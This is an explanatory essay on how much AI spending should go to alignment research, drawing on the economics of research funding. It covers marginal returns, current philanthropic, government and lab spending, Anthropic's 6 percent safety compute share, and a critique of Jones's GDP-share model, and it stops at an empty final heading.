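# How much of AI spending should go to alignment research: what the economics of research funding can say

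## What the question asks and the economics it needs

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. It is part of safety research, which also covers misuse, evaluations and security, and most spending figures are for safety research as a whole. AI companies, governments and charitable foundations pay for this work, but the companies spend far more on capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute (computing power) in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Some researchers and economists want a much larger effort, and whether they are right depends on what the extra money would buy.

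Suppose a lab and a foundation each have another million dollars to spend. The lab could fund alignment research, train a stronger model, or serve more customers. The foundation could fund alignment research or buy malaria medicine. Each has to judge whether alignment research is a better use of the money than its alternatives. Because those alternatives differ, the lab and the foundation can reach different answers from the same facts.

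### Share, total and speed

Arguments about alignment funding often run separate questions together. One is what share of a fixed budget should go to alignment. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan describes a lab that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers, so any extra safety compute has to come out of the other two uses. Another question is how much a whole society should spend before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, concludes that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he tries.

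When a lab's budget grows, the total it spends on safety can rise even if the share stays the same. In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a lab that keeps safety at 5 percent of its compute will also double its safety compute every six months.

Speed matters too, because a sum that makes sense over ten years may be mostly waste if it arrives in one. One reader of a forum post titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand) replied to Jones's argument by asking how much risk reduction each dollar buys, which bears on the total. The same reader worried that a sudden $100 billion a year would do more harm than good, given how many people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse. Someone could accept Jones's total in full and still share this worry about speed.

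### Average and marginal return

The average return on research is the total value it produced divided by its total cost. The marginal return is the value the next dollar would produce. Only the marginal return matters to someone deciding how to spend another million dollars, but the average return is much easier to calculate.

Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the GDP estimate) and Summers show how wide the gap can be in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022). The United States spends about 2.7 percent of GDP on research and development, and income per person grows about 1.8 percent a year. If the research causes the growth, skipping one year of it would leave people 1.8 percent poorer in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, avoiding that permanent loss is worth 36 percent of one year's GDP. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives an average benefit of $13.30 per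 dollar of research and development.

To estimate what the marginal dollar brings, Jones and Summers have to assume how quickly returns diminish. If progress rises in strict proportion to effort, the next dollar also brings $13.30. If keeping growth steady takes ever more researchers, as the historical record suggests, it brings between $3.70 and $11.40, depending on how much today's discoveries make later ones easier or harder. They find no clear evidence on that last point. They offer one reason to expect the marginal return to be close to the average. Funders are bad at predicting which projects will succeed, so the projects they reject may be nearly as good as the ones they fund. How far this applies to alignment depends on how well its funders can tell strong proposals from weak ones.

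A high marginal return does not by itself justify more spending, because the money may do more good elsewhere. Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, estimated for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, that a marginal dollar of research in general does as much good as giving $45 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. That is a score of 45 on the funder's scale. A dollar in cash to someone living on $500 a year scored 100, and the funder's bar for its health and development grants was 1,000, about 22 times the score for research.

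### Elasticity

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. If a field's output grows as a fixed power of its spending, that power is the elasticity, and the marginal return is the elasticity times the average return. Davidson assumed that the marginal research dollar yields 75 percent as much progress as the average one, which implies an elasticity of 0.75. At that value, doubling spending raises output by 68 percent, compared with 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.25.

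Gan's assumptions put safety research near the low figure. At the starting allocation, half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute (the lab learns it from studying models already in use, for example), and the other half grows with the square root of dedicated compute. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth. Gan chose these values for illustration, and nobody measured them.

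Funders use the word more loosely. In Open Philanthropy's post *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*, a cause is "elastic" if its cost-effectiveness falls little as it receives more money. The two uses are consistent, since the output of such a cause grows nearly in proportion to spending.

### Saturation and absorptive capacity

Jones and Summers give two possible causes of steeply diminishing returns. There may be few promising lines of work left, given what people already know, or few additional people with the talent to pursue them. They doubt that either limit constrains American research as a whole, but a small, young field could be different.

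A field is saturated when more researchers and more money add little new knowledge. Its absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can use in a given period before extra money mostly raises pay or funds much weaker work. A field can reach its absorptive capacity while far from saturated if it has plenty of open problems but too few experienced people to supervise new staff this year. Time and training would fix that shortage but would do little for a saturated field.

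Funders use "absorptive capacity" to mean a field's ability to use money, but the term has another meaning in research on companies. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, use it for a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. Firms acquire this ability largely from what they already know, often as a by-product of their own research, and a firm that neglects an area early may be unable to enter it later. This idea has some bearing on funding. If researchers learn by working on related problems, this year's grants partly determine how much money the field can use in three years, and a funder who waits for capacity to appear before spending may wait a long time.

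### Dividing a budget

Economists' standard rule is that money is well divided when the last dollar spent on each use yields the same value. If the last dollar yields more in one use than in another, moving money to the first raises the total value until diminishing returns make the two yields equal.

*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy applies the rule. In its example, a funder chooses between malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States. Malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, and a year's preventive medicine costs $5 to $6.50 per child. The funder starts with the cheapest malaria opportunities and turns to cancer only when the next dollar spent on malaria would save no more lives than a dollar spent on cancer. A large enough funder supports both but gives far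 more to malaria. The method needs a common unit, which here is lives saved. The paper covers Open Philanthropy's health and development grants but not its work on global catastrophic risks, where such a unit is much harder to find.

For alignment, a simple formula shows what the rule implies. Let the value of an AI programme depend on alignment effort A and capability effort C as

V = A^a × C^b

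and let a unit of each cost the same. The exponents a and b are elasticities: one percent more alignment effort raises value by a percent, and one percent more capability effort raises it by b percent. One more unit of alignment effort adds aV/A, and one more unit of capability effort adds bV/C. The rule requires these to be equal, so A/C = a/b, and the best share for alignment is a/(a+b). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.45, that comes to 0.05/0.50, or 10 percent.

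In this example, a lab that spends 5 percent on alignment gets about twice as much from its last alignment dollar as from its last capability dollar, so it should shift money toward alignment. At 20 percent, the last alignment dollar yields less than half as much as the last capability dollar, and the lab should shift money back to capabilities.

The formula does not depend on today's ratio of capability to alignment spending. If a were 0.01, the best share would be about 2 percent, and the lab that spends 5 percent on alignment would already be overspending. If a were 0.10, the best share would be 18 percent. A lopsided ratio is therefore weak evidence of underfunding on its own, and judging whether alignment is underfunded requires measuring the elasticities. The formula also does not give the right total budget. Doubling both exponents leaves the best share at 10 percent but removes diminishing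 returns to the budget as a whole, which makes the case for a bigger budget much stronger.

The formula does not work when catastrophe is possible. It implies that moving from a 5 percent share to the ideal 10 percent raises V by only about 1 percent, and that more capability always adds value, however little alignment work accompanies it. Neither can be right if a powerful, badly aligned system might escape human control. In Gan's model the danger rises with capability, and safety knowledge reduces all the danger that comes after it, so early safety work protects more than late work, which a single fixed share cannot capture. His main scenario starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a judgment he takes from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. An early shift of compute from customers to safety cuts that chance to 51 percent. If the starting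 figure is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These numbers depend on the assumed risks and are not forecasts, but they imply a much larger benefit from reallocation than the formula's 1 percent.

It also breaks down when one activity changes what the other is worth, because the exponents are then no longer constant. Stronger models may speed up alignment research or make it more urgent, and alignment research may itself make models more capable. Economists call an effect on people other than those who pay a spillover, and the capability gain from alignment research is one that can help or harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes judging safety work by whether it improves the balance between safety and capability. Its example is image recognition, where models that classify pictures more accurately also get better at flagging unusual inputs. A method that improves flagging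 only by raising accuracy should therefore not count as safety research. Gan finds that fixing the safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm unless the safety work also advances capability.

### Why labs may spend too little, and why they spend anything

A lab that divides its own budget perfectly may still spend too little on alignment from everyone else's point of view, because it pays the whole cost of the research but receives only part of the benefit. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen estimate that the marginal return to society from ordinary research is about four times the marginal return to the firm. *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen, 2010) reviewed the wider literature and also found higher returns to society than to firms, though the estimates were often imprecise.

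Other features of safety research widen the gap. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that firms have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Some of the output is also a public good, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes this case for difficult public tests of AI systems, which regulators, customers and rival researchers can all use while the maker bears the cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two reasons to suspect that the market undersupplies exploratory safety research: it needs money up front, and competitors can copy the ideas it produces. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so the argument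 rests on theory and on evidence from other industries.

Some safety work, however, pays for itself. A chatbot that insults customers or invents legal advice costs its owner money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The firms bear the cost of accidents, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the supplier has a reason to invest in safety even though no one blames it directly. But the supplier and the firms bargain over the fee, and the supplier captures only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures but not catastrophic ones, where the commercial motive is likely to be weakest.

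In the model, when the supplier does more safety training, the firms cut their own by an equivalent amount, so total safety does not rise until the supplier does more than the firms would have bought for themselves. The same could happen when a foundation spends a million dollars on alignment research. If a lab would have funded that research anyway, the foundation has in effect given the lab a million dollars to spend on something else, which may well be capability research.

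## Accounts: what is spent on alignment research now

Philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, and the British government's AI Security Institute has a yearly budget of £60 million. Anthropic alone may use more than $1 billion worth of compute a year on safety work. The Anthropic figure is partly guesswork, because labs publish less about their safety spending than foundations do, though they may well spend the most.

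### Foundations and other donors

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
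| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders together | about 20 | about 20 |
| Total | about 550 | about 1,800 |

Many of these numbers are rough. Coefficient Giving's $400 million includes only the public grants of two of its funds. Longview's website said it had moved a total of $89 million by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. The $350 million is based on the assumption that the second half of the year matches the first. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants by the summer and plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes this year. Its $250 million for AI safety is an estimate based on those two figures.

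The total counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving makes grants to BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders, which then makes its own grants. Part of Lightcone Commons's initial funding comes from Jaan Tallinn, who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving. But leaving out Lightcone Commons and all four smaller funders would lower the 2026 total by only about $40 million.

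A bigger problem is that the table covers much more than alignment research. Coefficient Giving also works on American AI policy. Macroscopic supports work on misuse and on the welfare of AI systems, and Tallinn's priorities include liability laws and certification of data centres. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The funders' totals don't show how much of the 2026 money went to alignment research. A third would be $600 million, and two-thirds would be $1.2 billion.

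Whatever the exact amount, spending is growing fast. If the forecasts hold, philanthropic funding for AI safety will more than triple in a year, with over nine-tenths of the increase coming from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. The risk that money could arrive faster than the field can use it is therefore already a practical concern, and whether that happens depends heavily on what these three organisations decide.

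### Governments

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) set the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year for the following four years, which the department describes as funding to maintain current operations. Under these plans, the institute's budget will shrink in real terms as prices rise, while philanthropic money triples. The department treats its figures as a guide and can move money between programmes, so the institute could still receive more.

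Only part of the AI Security Institute's budget pays for alignment research. The institute also tests leading models before their release and briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. Its own staff do research, and it funds research by others with more than £15 million in grants.

The institute's £240 million over four years is about 0.4 percent of the £58.5 billion that DSIT plans to spend on research and development. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the same period, nearly seven times the institute's budget. Some of that could also count as safety research, and other countries fund their own AI safety work, so total government spending on safety is at least £60 million a year. But even with five more institutes of the same budget, governments would still spend far less than the $1.8 billion expected from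 philanthropy.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

The most direct figure from inside a lab is Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent for the week from 13 to 20 July 2026. The company released it in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much research AI systems do themselves and how well people oversee AI agents.

The 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes compute used to answer customers' requests. Anthropic produced the number itself, but it plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data so they can check such measurements. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose to track compute partly because it is among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify.

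One week is a short measurement period. If a large training run raised the rest of the lab's research compute by half, the safety share would fall from 6 percent to about 4 percent, even though the safety teams kept the same amount of compute. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if the leading labs agree to slow down.

The company adds that safety work often needs less compute than training does. Safety's share of compute may therefore be well below its share of people or money. Suppose a lab spends three-quarters of its research budget on compute and a quarter on staff, and its safety teams have 6 percent of the compute and 15 percent of the staff. Safety then takes about 8 percent of the research budget. The staff figures are invented, but they illustrate why 6 percent of compute may not equal 6 percent of research spending.

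### What 6 percent is worth

Anthropic plans to go public, and its accounts allow a rough conversion into dollars. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It was $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Both figures combine research with serving customers, so the research share has to be assumed.

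If all of the $10 billion had gone to research, 6 percent of it would be $600 million, and that is the upper limit. The hypothetical lab in Gan's model uses 55 percent of its compute for research. At that proportion, Anthropic's research compute cost about $5.5 billion in the quarter and its safety compute about $330 million. The company's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports. The same $330 million then gives quite different safety shares:

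| Total | Size in the quarter | Safety compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute (assumed) | $5.5 billion | 6 percent |
| All compute and infrastructure | $10 billion | 3.3 percent |
| All operating expenses | $17.5 billion | 1.9 percent |

The share is even smaller when measured against the world's AI compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of that compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced labs together probably used less than half. If each of those labs gave safety 3.3 percent of its compute, as Anthropic does in this calculation, safety work at those labs would use less than 1.7 percent of the world's AI compute.

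The same accounts include Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, but these offer no useful comparison with the $330 million, because they stretch over about two decades and the $330 million covers three months. The commitments and leases are worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Dividing the $330 million by that sum gives about 0.04 percent, which makes the share look misleadingly small.

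The right total for calculating alignment's share depends on the decision. A lab dividing its research budget between alignment and capabilities should use research compute, because serving customers' requests is neither kind of research. A lab that might also take compute away from its customers, as in Gan's model, should use all of its compute. By that measure, Anthropic's 3.3 percent would be below the 5 percent at which Gan's lab starts.

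The dollar figure is less certain than the percentages because it extrapolates from one week in July to a whole quarter and values every hour of compute at the same price. Rijo reports that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term contracts, which cost Anthropic much more than its multi-year ones. If the safety teams mostly used compute from the multi-year contracts, their compute cost less than $330 million. Salaries would add to the total.

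Anthropic's spending on safety compute is large compared with philanthropy, even allowing for a wide margin of error. At $330 million a quarter, it would come to about $1.3 billion a year, almost three-quarters of what all philanthropic funders together expect to give in 2026. It may also be growing faster than philanthropic funding. You finds that Anthropic's compute spending quadruples each year, and its safety compute would grow at the same rate if its share stayed constant.

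Some of Anthropic's money may also reach the field through its programme for matching employees' donations. The quarter's expenses include $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for the programme, which is more than the philanthropic total for 2026. If a sizeable part of those donations goes to AI safety, the funder table will look very different in a few years.

### Counting what labs publish

For other labs, outsiders have tried to infer the safety share from published research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) compared three of them, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. The author used a Google language model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Items rated more likely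 than not to be about safety counted as safety research, and the author then estimated how each lab's share had changed over time.

OpenAI's safety share had risen, and DeepMind's had risen slightly, though much of DeepMind's output concerned applications. Anthropic's had clearly fallen. The author, who wants labs to devote a very high share to safety, concluded that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. The evidence for that ranking is weak because the labs' 90 percent confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. The fall at Anthropic is the firmest result, but it may only mean that the product and capability teams had begun to publish more.

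The three collections are also hard to compare. DeepMind's index lists papers of every kind, including many on science unrelated to language models, while OpenAI is more selective about what it posts on its front page. Readers pointed out that Anthropic publishes some of its safety research only on a separate alignment site, which the count had missed. Every item had the same weight, so a short post counted as much as a year's work by a large team.

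Better data could fix these faults, but it would not fix the bias from selective publication. Labs rarely publish research that would help a rival improve its best models, but they publish safety research much more freely. Suppose a lab runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the capability projects. Safety then makes up 47 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its projects. If the lab becomes more secretive and publishes only four or five capability projects, the safety share of its publications rises above 60 percent with no change in the research. OpenAI's rising share could reflect more safety work, more secrecy about capabilities, or both. Publication counts don't show which, so they are poor evidence of how a lab divides its effort.

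### Research that serves both ends

Figures from inside the labs avoid the problem of secrecy, but someone still has to decide what counts as safety research. Training a model to reliably follow instructions makes it both easier to control and a better product. A lab could enter the cost under safety or capabilities, or split it between the two.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard set of accounts to let outsiders see whether a lab is slowing its capability research. Their main concern is therefore to catch all of that research. A lab would log every job that runs on its chips, including the job's owner, chip type, time, and the data or code involved. It would convert the hours on different chips into one unit, classify each job with the help of AI and human reviewers, and publish the resulting split, perhaps every two weeks.

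They illustrate the accounts with an invented lab:

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 percent |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4 percent |
| Automatic checks for misuse by customers | 4 percent |
| Serving customers | 19 percent |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2 percent |
| Idle chips | 7 percent |

Any job that improves capabilities at all counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This rule is stricter than the one proposed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which would count work as safety research if it improves safety more than capabilities. The choice of rule greatly affects the result. In the example, research with minimal effect on capabilities is 4 of the 68 points of research compute, or about 6 percent, which is close to Anthropic's figure. If a tenth of the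 capability research also served safety and the lab reclassified it, the share would rise to about 15 percent with no change in the research itself. Two labs that both report "6 percent" may be doing very different amounts of safety research if they classify mixed projects differently.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend this kind of strictness. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to classify every project correctly, so they prefer to err on the side of calling projects "capabilities". Mislabeling a harmless project this way does little damage to an effort to slow AI down, while letting real capability research through as "safety" could defeat the effort. The simplest rule without loopholes would count everything a lab does as capability research, but then the lab could not use any of its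 compute on safety.

That choice makes sense for enforcing a slowdown, but it is a poor way to measure alignment research because it deliberately excludes useful mixed work from the safety column. Counting everything outside the capability column as safety would cause the opposite error, since Westover and Sheffield would also leave some narrow product development out of the capability total. Their rules treat activities that use little compute as negligible, so a theoretical paper that took two people a year would barely register. An account meant to guide alignment funding would need a separate column for mixed projects and some record of staff time.

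The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes an audit for labs that must devote a minimum amount of compute to safety. Auditors would check that a lab published all the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to separate safety progress from capability progress. The lab would have little reason to count valuable capability research as safety work, since its competitors could read it. This should improve how labs use the compute, but it would not show how much of the published work was alignment research.

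### Monitoring and other running costs

Some spending makes AI safer but is not research. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that it adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers. That percentage is relative to the monitored work, not to OpenAI's total compute. If the system covered a tenth of the lab's compute, it would add 2 percent to the total.

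Monitoring of this kind can still be expensive relative to a research budget. If it covered 30 percent of a lab's research compute, it would add 6 percent to the total, as much as Anthropic's entire safety share. A lab that counted it as safety work could nearly double its reported safety share without starting any new studies. Dean and Larsen avoid part of this confusion by separating automatic misuse checks from research.

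There are good reasons to count monitoring separately from alignment research. A factory that hires more inspectors has fewer accidents, but its engineers do not necessarily learn how to build a safer machine. Monitoring costs also rise with the amount of work monitored, whereas a research result can protect every later model at little extra cost. The separation is not perfect, because researchers may learn a good deal about how models misbehave from monitoring records.

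Delays are even harder to include in an account of spending. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its newest models for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its systems. It put its largest planned training run on hold too, according to Constantin. The time lost to both decisions may have been worth far more to the company than the compute used for monitoring, but because lost time isn't a purchase, none of these figures would include it.

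## Economic models of how much society should spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks the United States alone should spend at least 1 percent of its GDP on reducing the danger from AI, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year. By comparison, this year's philanthropic giving to AI safety and a year of Anthropic's safety compute together come to roughly $3 billion. Jones reaches his estimate without counting future generations or assuming that catastrophe is likely. He uses the same method American regulators use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

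Regulators start from what people will give up to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use a value of about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

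Jones's other benchmark is Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity was higher, at 5 or 10 percent depending on the question.

### A choice between consumption and safety

In the model, a society has a fixed income y. It can consume an amount c or spend an amount x on making extinction less likely. After a period of some years, humanity either dies out, with probability δ(x), or survives and enjoys a future worth V. The society chooses x to maximise

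u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the well-being that people get from consumption today, and β discounts the future slightly. At the best level of x, the last dollar of safety spending adds as much expected well-being as the last dollar of consumption. This is the same rule that divides a budget between malaria and cancer. Writing s for the share of income that goes to safety, Jones rearranges the rule as

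s / (1 − s) = elasticity of risk to spending × risk × value of life

The value of life is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

He first tries two numbers he considers low, a risk of 1 percent and an elasticity of 0.01. With that elasticity, one percent more spending would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent, and the best share of GDP is also about 1.8 percent.

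### The baseline and its results

For a fuller answer the model needs a curve that relates total spending to risk. Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Each extra dollar removes less than the one before because less removable risk is left. He chooses α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on reducing it.

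| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50 percent | 0 to 100 percent |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes | 50 percent | 0 to 99 percent |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

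Under the baseline assumptions, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The best policy in the January 2025 draft is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3 percent. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share would be 5.9 percent.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

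An average of 8 percent of GDP would be more than twice what the United States spends on all research and development. But the model's "mitigation" covers much more than alignment research. Covid cost 4 percent of GDP mainly because people stayed at home and bought less. In his slides, Jones lists slowing AI development and concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research, among the possible ways to lower the risk. The model would count the income lost by slowing down as spending, even though that income would not fund any researchers.

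### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

The problem with the 15.8 percent is that the spending costs about four times what its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP. In a March 2025 version of Jones's paper, that spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. By the time the risk arrives, a 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40, and in the draft those remaining years are worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is therefore worth about 0.4 years of GDP.

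In the draft, even removing all the avoidable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP, or 6 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which is less than it would cost.

The equation mistakenly includes only one year of safety spending in the cost, but all ten years in the reduction of risk. It measures the value of life in years of consumption, so it should measure the cost of safety in the same way. Giving up 15.8 percent of consumption for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption, but the equation uses 0.158.

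Jones's draft uses a shortcut to decide whether any spending is worthwhile. It multiplies the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP (0.5) by the number of years of spending (10) and by the value of removing the avoidable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). The result is 3, and anything above 1 means that some spending is worthwhile. But the sacrifice also lasts ten years, so the result should be divided by ten. That gives 0.3, which is below the threshold.

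Without the shortcut's approximations, the figure is 0.42, so the first dollar of safety spending buys 42 cents' worth of safety, and every later dollar buys less. Under his baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend is therefore zero. The answer is the same when counting only a single year of spending and a single year's effect.

The correction does not abolish the case for spending. It makes that case depend much more on the size of the risk. The table keeps all the other baseline assumptions and changes only the initial risk:

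| Extinction risk with no spending | Best share of GDP, cost counted for one year | Best share of GDP, cost counted for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent | 0 |
| 1 percent | 15.8 percent | 0 |
| 2 percent | 23.2 percent | 0 |
| 5 percent | 33 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 10 percent | 40 percent | 15.8 percent |

Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. A very large programme is still defensible at the researchers' median of 5 or 10 percent, but not at 1 percent, at least with the baseline effectiveness. Counting the cost for every year also raises the share of simulation runs in which the best budget is zero from 33 percent to roughly 85 percent. If the initial risk can be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, the best budget is zero in about half of runs.

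The rough 1.8 percent needs the same adjustment. It expresses spending over the whole period as a percentage of one year's GDP, so over ten years it comes to 0.18 percent a year. That is still about $56 billion a year, many times current spending. The rough calculation gives a positive amount even where the full model gives zero, because it holds the elasticity at 0.01 however small the budget is. With a constant elasticity, the first few dollars yield enormous returns, so spending nothing is never best. The curve in the full model limits the return on the first dollar. The answer depends heavily on which assumption better describes safety work, and the choice between them is a guess.

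The published chapter appears to repeat the mistake. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by the editors Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, gives the chapter's baseline estimate as around 16 percent, which is consistent with counting the cost for one year. In January 2026, Gilson still reported the same results as in the draft, with an average slightly above 8 percent and a best budget of zero in about a third of the simulations.

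### What the money is supposed to do

The assumption that matters most is how much risk reduction each dollar buys, which a reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked about. Jones assumed rather than measured how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove. He used 50 percent as a baseline and tried nearly the whole range from 0 to 100. In his slides for *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks over the elasticity of 0.01. He also pointed out that the nature of the investment is less clear for AI than it was for Covid.

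The baseline is in some ways pessimistic because it assumes that removing half of the avoidable risk would take a year's American GDP, about $31 trillion. Many people who work on alignment would expect it to take far less. The same curve can be used to work out the effect of that belief, with the cost counted properly. If the risk is 1 percent and money can remove half of it, removing that half is worth about $11.5 trillion to the United States, using Jones's values for American lives.

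| Cost of removing half the avoidable risk | Best total over ten years | Best amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| $31 trillion (the baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| $1 trillion | $3 trillion | $300 billion |
| $100 billion | $630 billion | $63 billion |
| $10 billion | $96 billion | $10 billion |

If removing the avoidable risk would take $1 trillion, the best budget is close to 1 percent of GDP a year, as originally recommended. If it would take $10 billion, then $10 billion a year is enough, because little avoidable risk would soon be left. People who are very confident in alignment research should therefore want a smaller budget than people who think it works moderately well. For the same 1 percent risk, the right budget ranges from nothing to $300 billion a year, depending on how effective the research is, which nobody has measured.

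Even these figures include no limit on how quickly money can be put to use. Risk in the model depends only on the total spent before the danger arrives, so spending $3 trillion in the first year would reduce it as much as spending $300 billion a year for ten years. In practice, $300 billion would pay for 300,000 researchers at $1 million each, including compute, and a country cannot train that many in a year. Covid is a misleading comparison here because staying at home needed no special training, so people could give up 4 percent of GDP within weeks.

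Lashkari raised the related objection that the model includes only one spending decision, while in reality information about the danger arrives over time. A government could start with a moderate budget and raise it if the research proved useful. This option makes early spending more attractive than the model suggests when that spending produces information about what works, but it makes an immediate jump to several percent of GDP less attractive.

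He also questioned whether safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the danger would affect how AI develops. Gan's model of a lab's compute deals with this more directly than the GDP calculation does, because in Gan's model capability research adds to the danger that safety research has to reduce.

### Whose lives and whose money

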